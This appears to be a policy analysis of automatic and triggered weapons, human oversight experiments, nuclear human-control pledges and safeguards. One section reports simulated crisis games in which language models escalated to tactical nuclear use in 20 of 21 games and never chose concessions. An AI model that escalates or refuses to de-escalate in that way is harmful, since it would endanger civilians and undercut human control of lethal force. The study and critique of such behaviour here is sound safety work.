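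Automation contributed to this shootdown by failing to identify the jets as friendly, which would have stopped the captain from shooting. Nothing in the published findings suggests that an automatic mode launched the missiles, and the investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy's own summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor integrated training, cohesion and backup and doesn't mention the equipment, so anyone who read only that summary would think the failure was entirely human.

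Three days after the mistake aboard the Gettysburg, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The plane crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded close to it. Early reports identified the weapon as a Pantsir, which has a response time of about six seconds, but Russia hasn't said which mode its crew was using.

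Small drones will probably make such mistakes more common, because they are hard to tell from other slow objects and often fly where civilian aircraft do. Pressure to shoot is also growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the US defence secretary has told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The order concerns approvals by people, not automatic fire. But anyone who later uses such records to set the conditions for automatic fire will also need equally careful records of mistaken shots, to weigh the risk of firing against the risk of holding back.

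Nobody can calculate from these cases how often automatic defences go wrong. Investigators write long reports about a lost jet, while a correct interception usually gets at most a line in a press release. Armed forces also rarely publish how many hours a weapon spent in automatic mode or how many harmless objects it correctly ignored. The Houthis tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times in little over a year, so the Gettysburg's mistakes on one night may be part of a fairly good overall record.

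The lessons may not carry over to nuclear weapons either. Nuclear forces use codes and separate launch orders, which make it much harder to arm a weapon by accident, as the tactical director did in 2003. But the main safeguard that Scharre and Horowitz describe, stopping the weapon after its first error, would help very little if that error were a nuclear strike. Air-defence crews can also learn from mistakes made in real engagements.

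### Weapons that aim at the source

When a weapon's sensor determines where the enemy is, the weapon can hit the wrong target, as missiles that home on radars have done. In April 1972 American aircraft off Vietnam fired anti-radar missiles that struck an American warship, the Worden, and killed a sailor. In 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an anti-radar missile hit a house on the outskirts of Sofia, in Bulgaria, which wasn't fighting in the war. In both cases, people had launched the missiles at what they thought were enemy radars, but the missiles' sensors could not identify whose radar they had found.

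Israel's Harpy drone leaves even more to the sensor, because nobody chooses beforehand which radar it will attack. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that it was the only loitering weapon in service that searched for targets and attacked them without human supervision. Sharkey and Brehm point out that its operators assume any radar of the right kind belongs to an anti-aircraft site. That assumption is reasonable over enemy territory where nobody else is operating, but riskier where several countries use the same equipment. Well over a dozen countries use the Patriot air-defence system, for example.

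Within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him and fired at the battery. Bode and Watts report that he destroyed it. The warning was accurate, but the battery had targeted him by mistake. Much the same happens in Bereanu's model of accidental nuclear war. If both the battery and the jet had been fully automatic, nobody would have had a chance to stop the exchange.

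Radars that track shells in flight can locate the gun that fired them before the shells land. Armies can send that location directly to their own guns, but there seems to be no public evidence that any army lets those guns fire without a crew.

Return fire can kill civilians even when the attacker's position is calculated correctly. On 18 April 1996, Hezbollah fighters in southern Lebanon fired mortars a few hundred metres from a United Nations compound at Qana, where about 800 civilians were sheltering. Israeli artillery fired back, and shells that landed in the compound killed more than 100 people. Israel said it had aimed at the mortars and blamed errors in its maps, while a UN investigation concluded that a simple mistake was unlikely. People, not an automatic system, ordered that fire. But a system set to fire automatically at the source of a mortar attack would have fired too, unless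 somebody had marked the compound on its map and drawn a wide enough boundary around it.

An automatic return strike also lets the attacker choose what it hits, a weakness that an interceptor mostly lacks. A mortar team can set up beside a hospital, fire and leave within a couple of minutes. Somebody could switch on a captured radar next to an embassy. The people who armed the system chose to fire at the source of an attack, but the enemy decides where that source will be.

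### Automatic retaliation in cyberspace

Attackers have the most freedom to do this on computer networks. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* magazine about an agency programme called MonsterMind. He said it would detect foreign cyberattacks from patterns in internet traffic and block them, and could strike back without human involvement. The agency did not confirm this, and no public evidence shows that the programme ever retaliated.

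Blocking hostile network traffic resembles interception. A mistaken block interrupts someone's connection, which an engineer can restore. Striking back is a form of return fire, and the apparent source of the attack is often innocent. Snowden gave the example of an attacker in one country who makes an attack appear to come from another, so that the automatic response disables a hospital there.

Automatic retaliation against a cyberattack could easily hit the wrong target. In one common technique, attackers send small requests to thousands of ordinary servers and forge the return address, so that the requests seem to come from the victim. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim, which overload its network. Because the replies really do come from those servers, a system that retaliated against their source would attack universities and businesses that had only answered requests.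 Better sensors on the victim's network would still identify the servers as the source. To find the attacker, investigators would have to trace the forged requests back through other people's networks, which can take weeks.

Speed is a good reason to automate blocking, since damage can spread in seconds, but not to automate retaliation, which rarely stops an attack that comes through hijacked machines and would usually be as effective a month later.

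### Mines

Early automatic weapons mostly operated at sea or in the air, where there is less to confuse a sensor. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) names landmines as the exception. A mine is the simplest triggered weapon, since its trigger may be only a spring under a plate. The victim sets it off, and because a mine can stay armed for decades, it may kill or maim someone who was not yet born when soldiers laid it.

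An anti-personnel mine meets only one of Sharkey's conditions, which is that it stays in a fixed place. It attacks people, lies where they walk, and stays active indefinitely. A soldier who buries one on a patrol route in wartime has some idea of who will come along, but nobody can predict who will cross the same ground in forty years, when it may be a pasture.

Governments gave much the same reasons for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which more than 160 countries have joined. The mines can't distinguish a soldier from a child, most recorded victims are civilians, and contaminated land can stay useless for farming long after a war. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which serving and retired officers endorsed, also found that the mines' limited military value didn't justify the harm.

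The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. Armies may keep the same kind of device, even with identical explosive and fragments, if a soldier detonates it by command. The treaty doesn't cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles. Its purpose was to reduce suffering, not to set out a theory of choice, but under its rule a decision to bury a mine can't replace a decision to detonate it when the target is a person.

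Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The five countries argued that keeping to the ban put them at a disadvantage because Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Minefields can slow an invading army and free scarce soldiers for use elsewhere. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a country at war leave until the war ends.

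A defender of triggered weapons could reasonably argue that these governments are deliberately choosing, in public and through their parliaments, to use force only against an invader who walks into a marked field. Finnish ministers have said that their mines will stay in storage in peacetime. The decision to arm them would then come much closer to an attack, when commanders would know who was coming and could evacuate people living nearby.

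Technology can also limit how long the decision stays in effect. Some American mines cannot explode without battery power, and their batteries run down within hours or at most about two weeks. This gives the mines the short activation that Sharkey asks for, and greatly reduces the danger to people who return after the war. Until the battery runs down, however, a mine will still explode under a refugee or a surrendering soldier, just as it would under an invader.

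## Experiments on people and AI models in crises

Nobody supervises a mine, but governments promise that a person can stop most other triggered weapons or must approve their shots. Experiments can test how well people supervise such machines, because researchers know the right answer and can deliberately make the machine give a wrong one.

### Taking a machine's word

The usual worry about human supervisors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output when it deserves more trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to find out what makes people prone to each error.

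Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

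People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the algorithm varied with their background in AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time after advice from the algorithm, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

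Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, however, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, even though they had no time limit and could see the whole aircraft. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by deferring. The survey is therefore better evidence about who follows a machine's advice than about who follows it too much.

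Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the damage more directly, in experiments with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers first reminded participants that errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

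When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. They reversed their decisions about the missile at similar rates. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41%, worse than chance, in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

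Lack of time doesn't explain this, because participants could study the image for as long as they liked. But the symbol had gone, so they could check the robot's answer only against a hazy memory. Participants who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who didn't. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring was sensible given that belief, but the belief was false. So a supervisor can have the final say and plenty of time, and still add nothing to the machine's judgement.

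More encouragingly, participants were less willing to change their minds when they had judged the people in the image to be civilians than when they had judged them to be enemies, so the robot was less likely to talk them into a strike than out of one.

Holbrook and colleagues didn't include a human adviser, so their participants might have deferred to any confident second opinion. Horowitz and Kahn compared human and algorithmic advisers, and their participants had no fixed preference for machines. They were most likely to follow a human analyst if both advisers had been extensively tested, but more likely to follow the algorithm if both were still in training.

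### Cadets who caught the machine's mistakes

Results were better at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The easier rounds in which the algorithm was wrong are the fairest test, because participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in those rounds members of the public followed the wrong advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. The cadets also behaved roughly as good supervisors should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm.

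The researchers think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. Skill at recognising aircraft could also explain it, since the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The two groups also took part three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a little course credit.

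Both groups also seem to have made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. The researchers report that cadets and civilians alike did this in about 45% of the rounds analysed, but that figure is probably too high. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if the analysis had included every easy round with AI advice. In many of those, the algorithm must have agreed with a first answer that was already correct, so participants who kept their answer weren't rejecting the advice.

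The cadets could check the algorithm against the picture, while the people who deferred to the robot had only their memory to check it against. The missile-warning officers of 1979 and 1980 differed from the Patriot crews of 2003 in much the same way. A person with a veto therefore seems to make the decision only when they have evidence that didn't come from the machine.

### What the veto experiments leave out

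Participants in these experiments had to give an answer, so they were close to being humans in the loop. A human on the loop can fail by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine hasn't prompted them. Participants also made their own judgement before they saw the machine's output, whereas an air-defence operator usually sees an object with the machine's label already attached. Both features favour human control more than many real systems would.

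Real threats were also common in the experiments. In Holbrook and colleagues' task, half of the symbols marked enemies. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for missile defence, because a supervisor whose system has been right 999 times in a row has had no practice at doubting it when it mistakes an airliner for a missile.

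Officers who handle nuclear warnings may have the reverse problem. Every known warning of a nuclear attack has been false, so they may have learned to expect another false one. Their scepticism would protect everybody until a real attack came. None of these experiments varied how often a real threat appeared, so none tested either pattern.

People may also trust machines on some questions and not on others. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often doubted that the robot understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. Written reasons are weaker evidence than how often people change their minds, but the contrast with the missile task is plausible.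 An officer who would never let a computer decide whether a strike is right may still believe its warning that missiles are coming. Under a policy of launching on warning, that belief may be enough to settle whether to launch.

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tried to reproduce the pressure of a nuclear warning in a virtual-reality simulation developed at Princeton University. The participant plays an American president who learns that many Russian missiles appear to be on their way. Advisers present a short list of retaliatory strikes, and the participant has about 15 minutes to choose. In the early results that the researchers described publicly, most participants ordered a nuclear strike.

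If real presidents behaved the same way, replacing them with an automatic trigger would add less danger than its critics fear. But the participants knew that nobody would die, and people who put on a headset to play a president in a nuclear crisis may feel that they are supposed to launch. The simulation also gives participants a menu of strikes that someone else prepared, which is realistic and probably makes it harder to reject them all.

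### Automated threats as their targets see them

Schelling argued that a threat gains force when nobody can take it back. His argument is about what the other side believes, so researchers can test it by asking people. Schwartz and Horowitz did this in three studies in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should join in ignoring it.

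Participants then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Some read that Putin keeps control of the launch. Others read that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect the missiles or aircraft, and that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the system is on.

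In the first study, with 800 members of the public, both explicit threats frightened people more than the vague one. With an explicit threat, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing Putin's red line fell from 54% to 45%. People who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read an equally explicit threat that left the launch to Putin. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the red line (20% compared with 10.9%).

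The wording may have contributed to this result. Participants given the automated version were told that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, while those given the other version were told that Putin would. Schwartz and Horowitz recognised that this was strong language, because a real system might let somebody override it. They left both lines out of the second study and out of the third, which surveyed members of Parliament (MPs).

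| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Wording | States who makes the final decision | Leaves this out | Leaves this out |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (39.1% with automation, 38.5% without) |
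| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher with automation | Slightly higher, but not significantly | Higher with automation, by 0.18 on a seven-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The results of the two later studies differ. In the second study, automation made the threat more believable but didn't clearly make people more willing to give in. The MPs thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when it was automated.

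Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates for a machine, which nobody can reason or bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine would be an easier excuse to give voters for backing down. Both explanations are guesses made after the experiment. The difference may also be partly chance, since there were only 117 MPs and the effect on the seven-point scale was small.

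*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the changes in attitude as "meaningful but modest". It also points out that a real government would have trouble proving to its enemies that the system was on without revealing how it worked, whereas survey participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. If automated threats are useful, governments also have a reason to bluff about them. The surveys therefore measured how people respond to an automatic system they know exists, which is probably the largest effect such a threat could have.

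Even so, the results help explain why a government might want a trigger that takes the choice away from its own leaders. Where the automated threat worked better, it was presumably because people thought Putin might not go through with a launch he controlled himself.

The scenario also weakens a general argument for triggered responses, that a machine limited to responding leaves the initiative to the attacker. Here Russia is the attacker, and its machine only responds because Putin has defined the trigger as NATO coming to Estonia's defence. A government could keep a promise to automate only responses and still use an automatic system to protect an invasion.

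The public thought an automated system much more likely to fire by accident. That fear could discourage governments from building one, but it could also help a government that makes a threat, because an opponent who fears an accident has one more reason to back down. The MPs didn't share this worry. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have assumed that a state would test such a system properly before using it.

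### Language models in charge of a nuclear crisis

An enemy facing a fixed trigger knows what will set it off, but a language model that decides how to respond is less predictable, even to the government that owns it. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crisis games against one another, with no human players.

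Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one. They picked from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne had given each option a score of up to 1,000, which the models couldn't see. A random accident sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and its opponent couldn't know this had happened.

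At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%), a result that made headlines. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes this as models having "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but the figure is the share of games, not of decisions. A single use was enough for a game to count, and some games lasted 40 turns. The models made about 650 moves in all. Payne's analysis of how opponents reacted to nuclear moves covers 268 of these, including alerts and posturing.

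The threshold for tactical nuclear use is also looser than it sounds, because Payne counts any move that scored 450 or more. A threat to launch a strategic strike scored 850, so a game could apparently qualify on a threat alone, or because an accident had raised a milder move to 450 or above. Confusingly, Payne also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that an accident escalated to all-out war.

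The rules of the game encouraged escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The scoring counted territory and military forces but not civilian deaths. A human player who wanted to win might well have used nuclear weapons too. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation by stating that the model's opportunity might not come again.

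Payne's best answer to this criticism is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. So the rules rewarded escalation but didn't force it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. When it played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

### The same model under a deadline

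GPT-5.2 showed much less restraint when the scenario set a time limit. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

This is the study's most important result for the claim that people settle a response beforehand. Officials who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might have armed it on that basis. But a real missile warning comes with a deadline, which their tests lacked, so they would hardly have chosen the model's response even though they had chosen the model.

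The models also rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of various sizes, and no model chose one in any game, even when losing badly. Their most accommodating choice was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7% of moves. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Failing to back down would be dangerous if both sides relied on such models, because accidents occurred in 86% of the games and the opponent always had to guess whether it was seeing an accident or an attack.

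Payne's games don't directly test triggered responses, however, because the models could act first whenever they liked. The games offer some evidence about whether these models hold back. But the models received an accurate report of every move, so the games didn't test whether they could recognise a false alarm, which a model in a warning system would have to do. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence and that newer models may behave differently.

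The games had no human players, so they can't show that models are more warlike than people. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected them. The study used older models and, like most such work, didn't follow a long crisis in which each side learns from the other's behaviour.

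Experienced people don't always hold back in war games either. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of games whose players included military officers and government officials from around the world. In one scenario, some groups had a way to hack into the enemy's nuclear command system, and between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. Those percentages can't be compared with Payne's 95%, because the games had different rules and Payne's models had many more chances to escalate.

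AI Frontiers makes a more basic objection to studies like Payne's: no government will put a model in this position. It argues that elected leaders and dictators alike trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, or to follow a machine's advice against their own views. Payne largely agrees that leaders won't hand over the decision, and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But he is concerned that models will influence the decision through target selection, assessments of escalation and advice.

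The objection seems too confident when applied to advice. A president may be hard to sway, but relies on reports from duty officers and analysts, who may be using a model to interpret sensor data. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study had the final say, and they followed the robot's suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

### Real commanders

Surveys and games are weakest as evidence of what people do when the deaths would be real, which matters most here. Fear might make a commander more careful than any participant, or more likely to accept whatever the system recommends. Unlike a participant, a commander who launches by mistake or fails to stop an attack also has to live with the consequences, or may die from them.

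The people in the studies differ from commanders in other ways. The cadets were students in their early twenties who hadn't yet spent years working with a system that was nearly always right. The MPs would debate a war over Estonia but wouldn't monitor radar themselves. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments worked alone, whereas officers in a warning centre can consult colleagues, who might catch a mistake or might reassure one another that the machine is right.

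Researchers could fix some of these problems by testing serving military crews in teams on realistic equipment. It would be harder to reproduce how rarely real attacks happen. If only one warning in 1,000 were genuine, the larger of the two robot experiments would have included about five genuine threats in more than 5,000 rounds, and nearly all participants would not have seen one.

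## Official commitments and proposed safeguards

In the robot experiments, people had the final say over each strike and often just followed the machine. Most official promises about nuclear weapons guarantee that a person will have the final say, but not that the person will have evidence from any source besides a machine. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a promise or endorsed the principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). Israel and North Korea have not, and North Korean law calls for an automatic strike if the country's command system is in danger.

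### The wording of the nuclear pledges

The narrowest promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In February 2026 India's foreign secretary told a disarmament conference that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". A leader could keep either promise and still rely on a machine to give the warning beforehand and carry out the launch afterwards.

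The United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Informing presumably includes the warnings and advice that reach a leader, and executing includes the steps between the order and the launch. France referred to this promise in its report for the 2026 review conference.

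Two hypothetical arrangements show how much the wording matters. In the first, a leader arms a system during a crisis, and it will launch at listed targets without further approval if its sensors report an attack. In the second, the leader must approve any launch, but the only evidence of an attack is a machine's warning that nobody has checked. The table gives the most natural reading of each text, but governments have not agreed on definitions that would settle which reading is correct.

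| Statement | Does it forbid a trigger that a leader has armed? | Does it forbid approval based only on a machine's warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Probably, since launching is critical to executing the decision | Possibly, if "involvement" means checking the warning |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Probably, since it applies "in all cases" | Possibly, but a person who only relays the warning might be enough |
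| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Unclear | No |
| US and Chinese presidents, 2024 | Unclear | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Probably not | No |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear | Probably not |
| Indian statement, 2026 | Unclear | No |
| Pakistani comment to the United Nations | Possibly, if control must be "meaningful" | Possibly, for the same reason |

Most of the doubtful entries in the middle column depend on whether arming the system counts as making the decision. If it does, the leader has made the decision and kept the promise.

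In its strategy, Britain promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Its letters of last resort extend a prime minister's control beyond death by recording a decision made in advance. A government that relies on such letters could hardly deny that an advance decision can be political control. In its white paper, China calls for weapons to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions", but a trigger armed by the country's leader would be authorised.

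In its 2026 report, Russia promises that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters (unofficial translation), with strict oversight by the top leadership. Perimeter would satisfy this promise if Yarynich described it correctly, because a leader switched it on and officers made the final choice. In 2024 Russia also opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. Pakistan supports using that phrase and urges others to adopt the principle, but has not quite promised to follow it.

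The wording of the American commitment has changed slightly. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The May 2026 report drops "all actions critical to" and promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the change may just be an editor's shortening. But the older text seems to require a person at every important step, while a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer one. Congress has separately made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That would probably rule out a machine that launches by itself, but it doesn't cover how the President learns of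 an attack.

A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear states to publish policies on command systems that use AI. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the resolution's aim that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A government with an armed trigger could reply that its machine doesn't initiate a decision and only carries out one that people have already made. The resolution also doesn't cover triggers that contain no AI, such as a seismic sensor wired to a command rocket. The promise in the 2022 joint paper is broader because it doesn't mention AI and applies whatever the technology.

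### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have dealt more directly with the argument that people make the choice when they set the parameters. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Under the draft *Rolling text* (2025) by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, a weapon can count as autonomous even if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)".

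On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with a revised definition. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the definition as covering a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair said before the adoption that a system falls under the definition if people set only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it, but not if the attackers themselves identified a particular formation as the target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction.

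The chair added that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a ship's gun that can kill is not excluded just because its navy bought it for defence. Pre-planned retaliation probably is excluded because people picked the targets, so the definition has the same odd result as the directive. Both cover who picks the target but not who judges that an attack has happened.

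However, the definition may cover the software behind a weapon. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. EJIL: Talk! argues that the new wording could cover anything in a network that might contribute to identifying or selecting a target, even if its role changes from one attack to the next. On that reading, a model that merges sensor data could need the legal review that many countries must give new weapons. It isn't clear whether the governments intended this. In August the ICRC (2026) had urged them not to weaken or narrow the definition.

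Turkey has formally stated a position close to the claim. Its delegate understood one provision to permit autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection. She also said that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. That is reasonable for a vehicle shooting at an incoming grenade, but "self-protection" is loose enough that an army could also use it to cover firing at the launcher.

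None of this is binding yet. The convention's members met again in November and agreed to develop rules within two years, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the consensus rule lets any country block an agreement. For now, governments that use automatic defences have a shared definition that probably covers those weapons, but no new duty to limit them.

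### Is a human in the loop enough?

Many critics of the nuclear pledges support them but think they leave out the more likely danger. One such critic is Shanahan, the general who rejected an American dead hand in 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he calls the growing agreement on human launch authority encouraging, but argues that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI may create "false confidence in the information that is shaping leaders' situational awareness".

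Information can pass through many systems before it reaches a president. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and ordinary intelligence and surveillance networks also feed into nuclear decisions. Suppose an analyst uses a language model to summarise reports of enemy troop movements, and another office uses the summary to judge whether a missile warning is plausible. The president might then hear that intelligence supports the warning, without knowing that a model had shaped that intelligence. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, partly because nobody may have time to ask during a crisis.

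In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, quotes this as a sign of how fast the technology is spreading. The statement doesn't show that AI judges missile warnings, since the command does many other things. But an officer there could follow every published pledge and still accept a model's interpretation of the data without checking it.

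Kimball also worries about the choice of response. If software devised a menu of strikes for each attack, a president would have only a few minutes to choose among them. People would still decide whether to hold back, but they would lose much of their say over what to hit and how hard. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

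Defenders of the pledges can argue that governments were able to agree to them because they are simple. Biden and Xi needed only one sentence, whereas the Geneva talks have gone on for more than a decade and governments still disagree about whether the result should be binding. Detailed rules for nuclear command would be even harder to agree on, because states would have to reveal how their most secret systems work, and Russia already objects to much of the vocabulary. A simple pledge also gives officials a reason to refuse a fully automatic design. Shanahan himself writes that the gravest risks, such as automating launch authority, are relatively easy to forbid.

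The reply is convincing about machines that launch by themselves, at least where a pledge's wording covers machines armed in advance. It is much less convincing about human approval based on an unchecked warning, because nobody has agreed that this would break a pledge. Promises this simple are also easy to drop. An early draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI contained the wording about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Kimball wants binding commitments and regular reports to an international group of experts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

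### Safeguards and the choices they restore

Some safeguards help people judge whether an attack is real, while others only limit the damage if people judge wrongly. The table compares seven safeguards using the questions a soldier answers before firing back.

| Safeguard | Questions it returns to people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding only after a confirmed attack | Who did it? Does it justify force? When? Hold back after all? | Forces and commanders lost in the attack |
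| Independent confirmation | Has an attack happened?, if people compare the sources | Time, and some missed attacks |
| Arming that expires | Who is the likely attacker? Would an attack justify force? | The system may be off when an attack comes |
| Limits on place and target type | What to hit? How hard?, if the limits include a number of shots | Threats outside the limits get through |
| Holding fire by default | When? Hold back after all? | No response if nobody can approve it in time |
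| Recall or abort | Hold back after all? | An enemy might block or fake the signal |
| Fail-safe reviews | None during the attack | Money, and exposure of secrets to reviewers |

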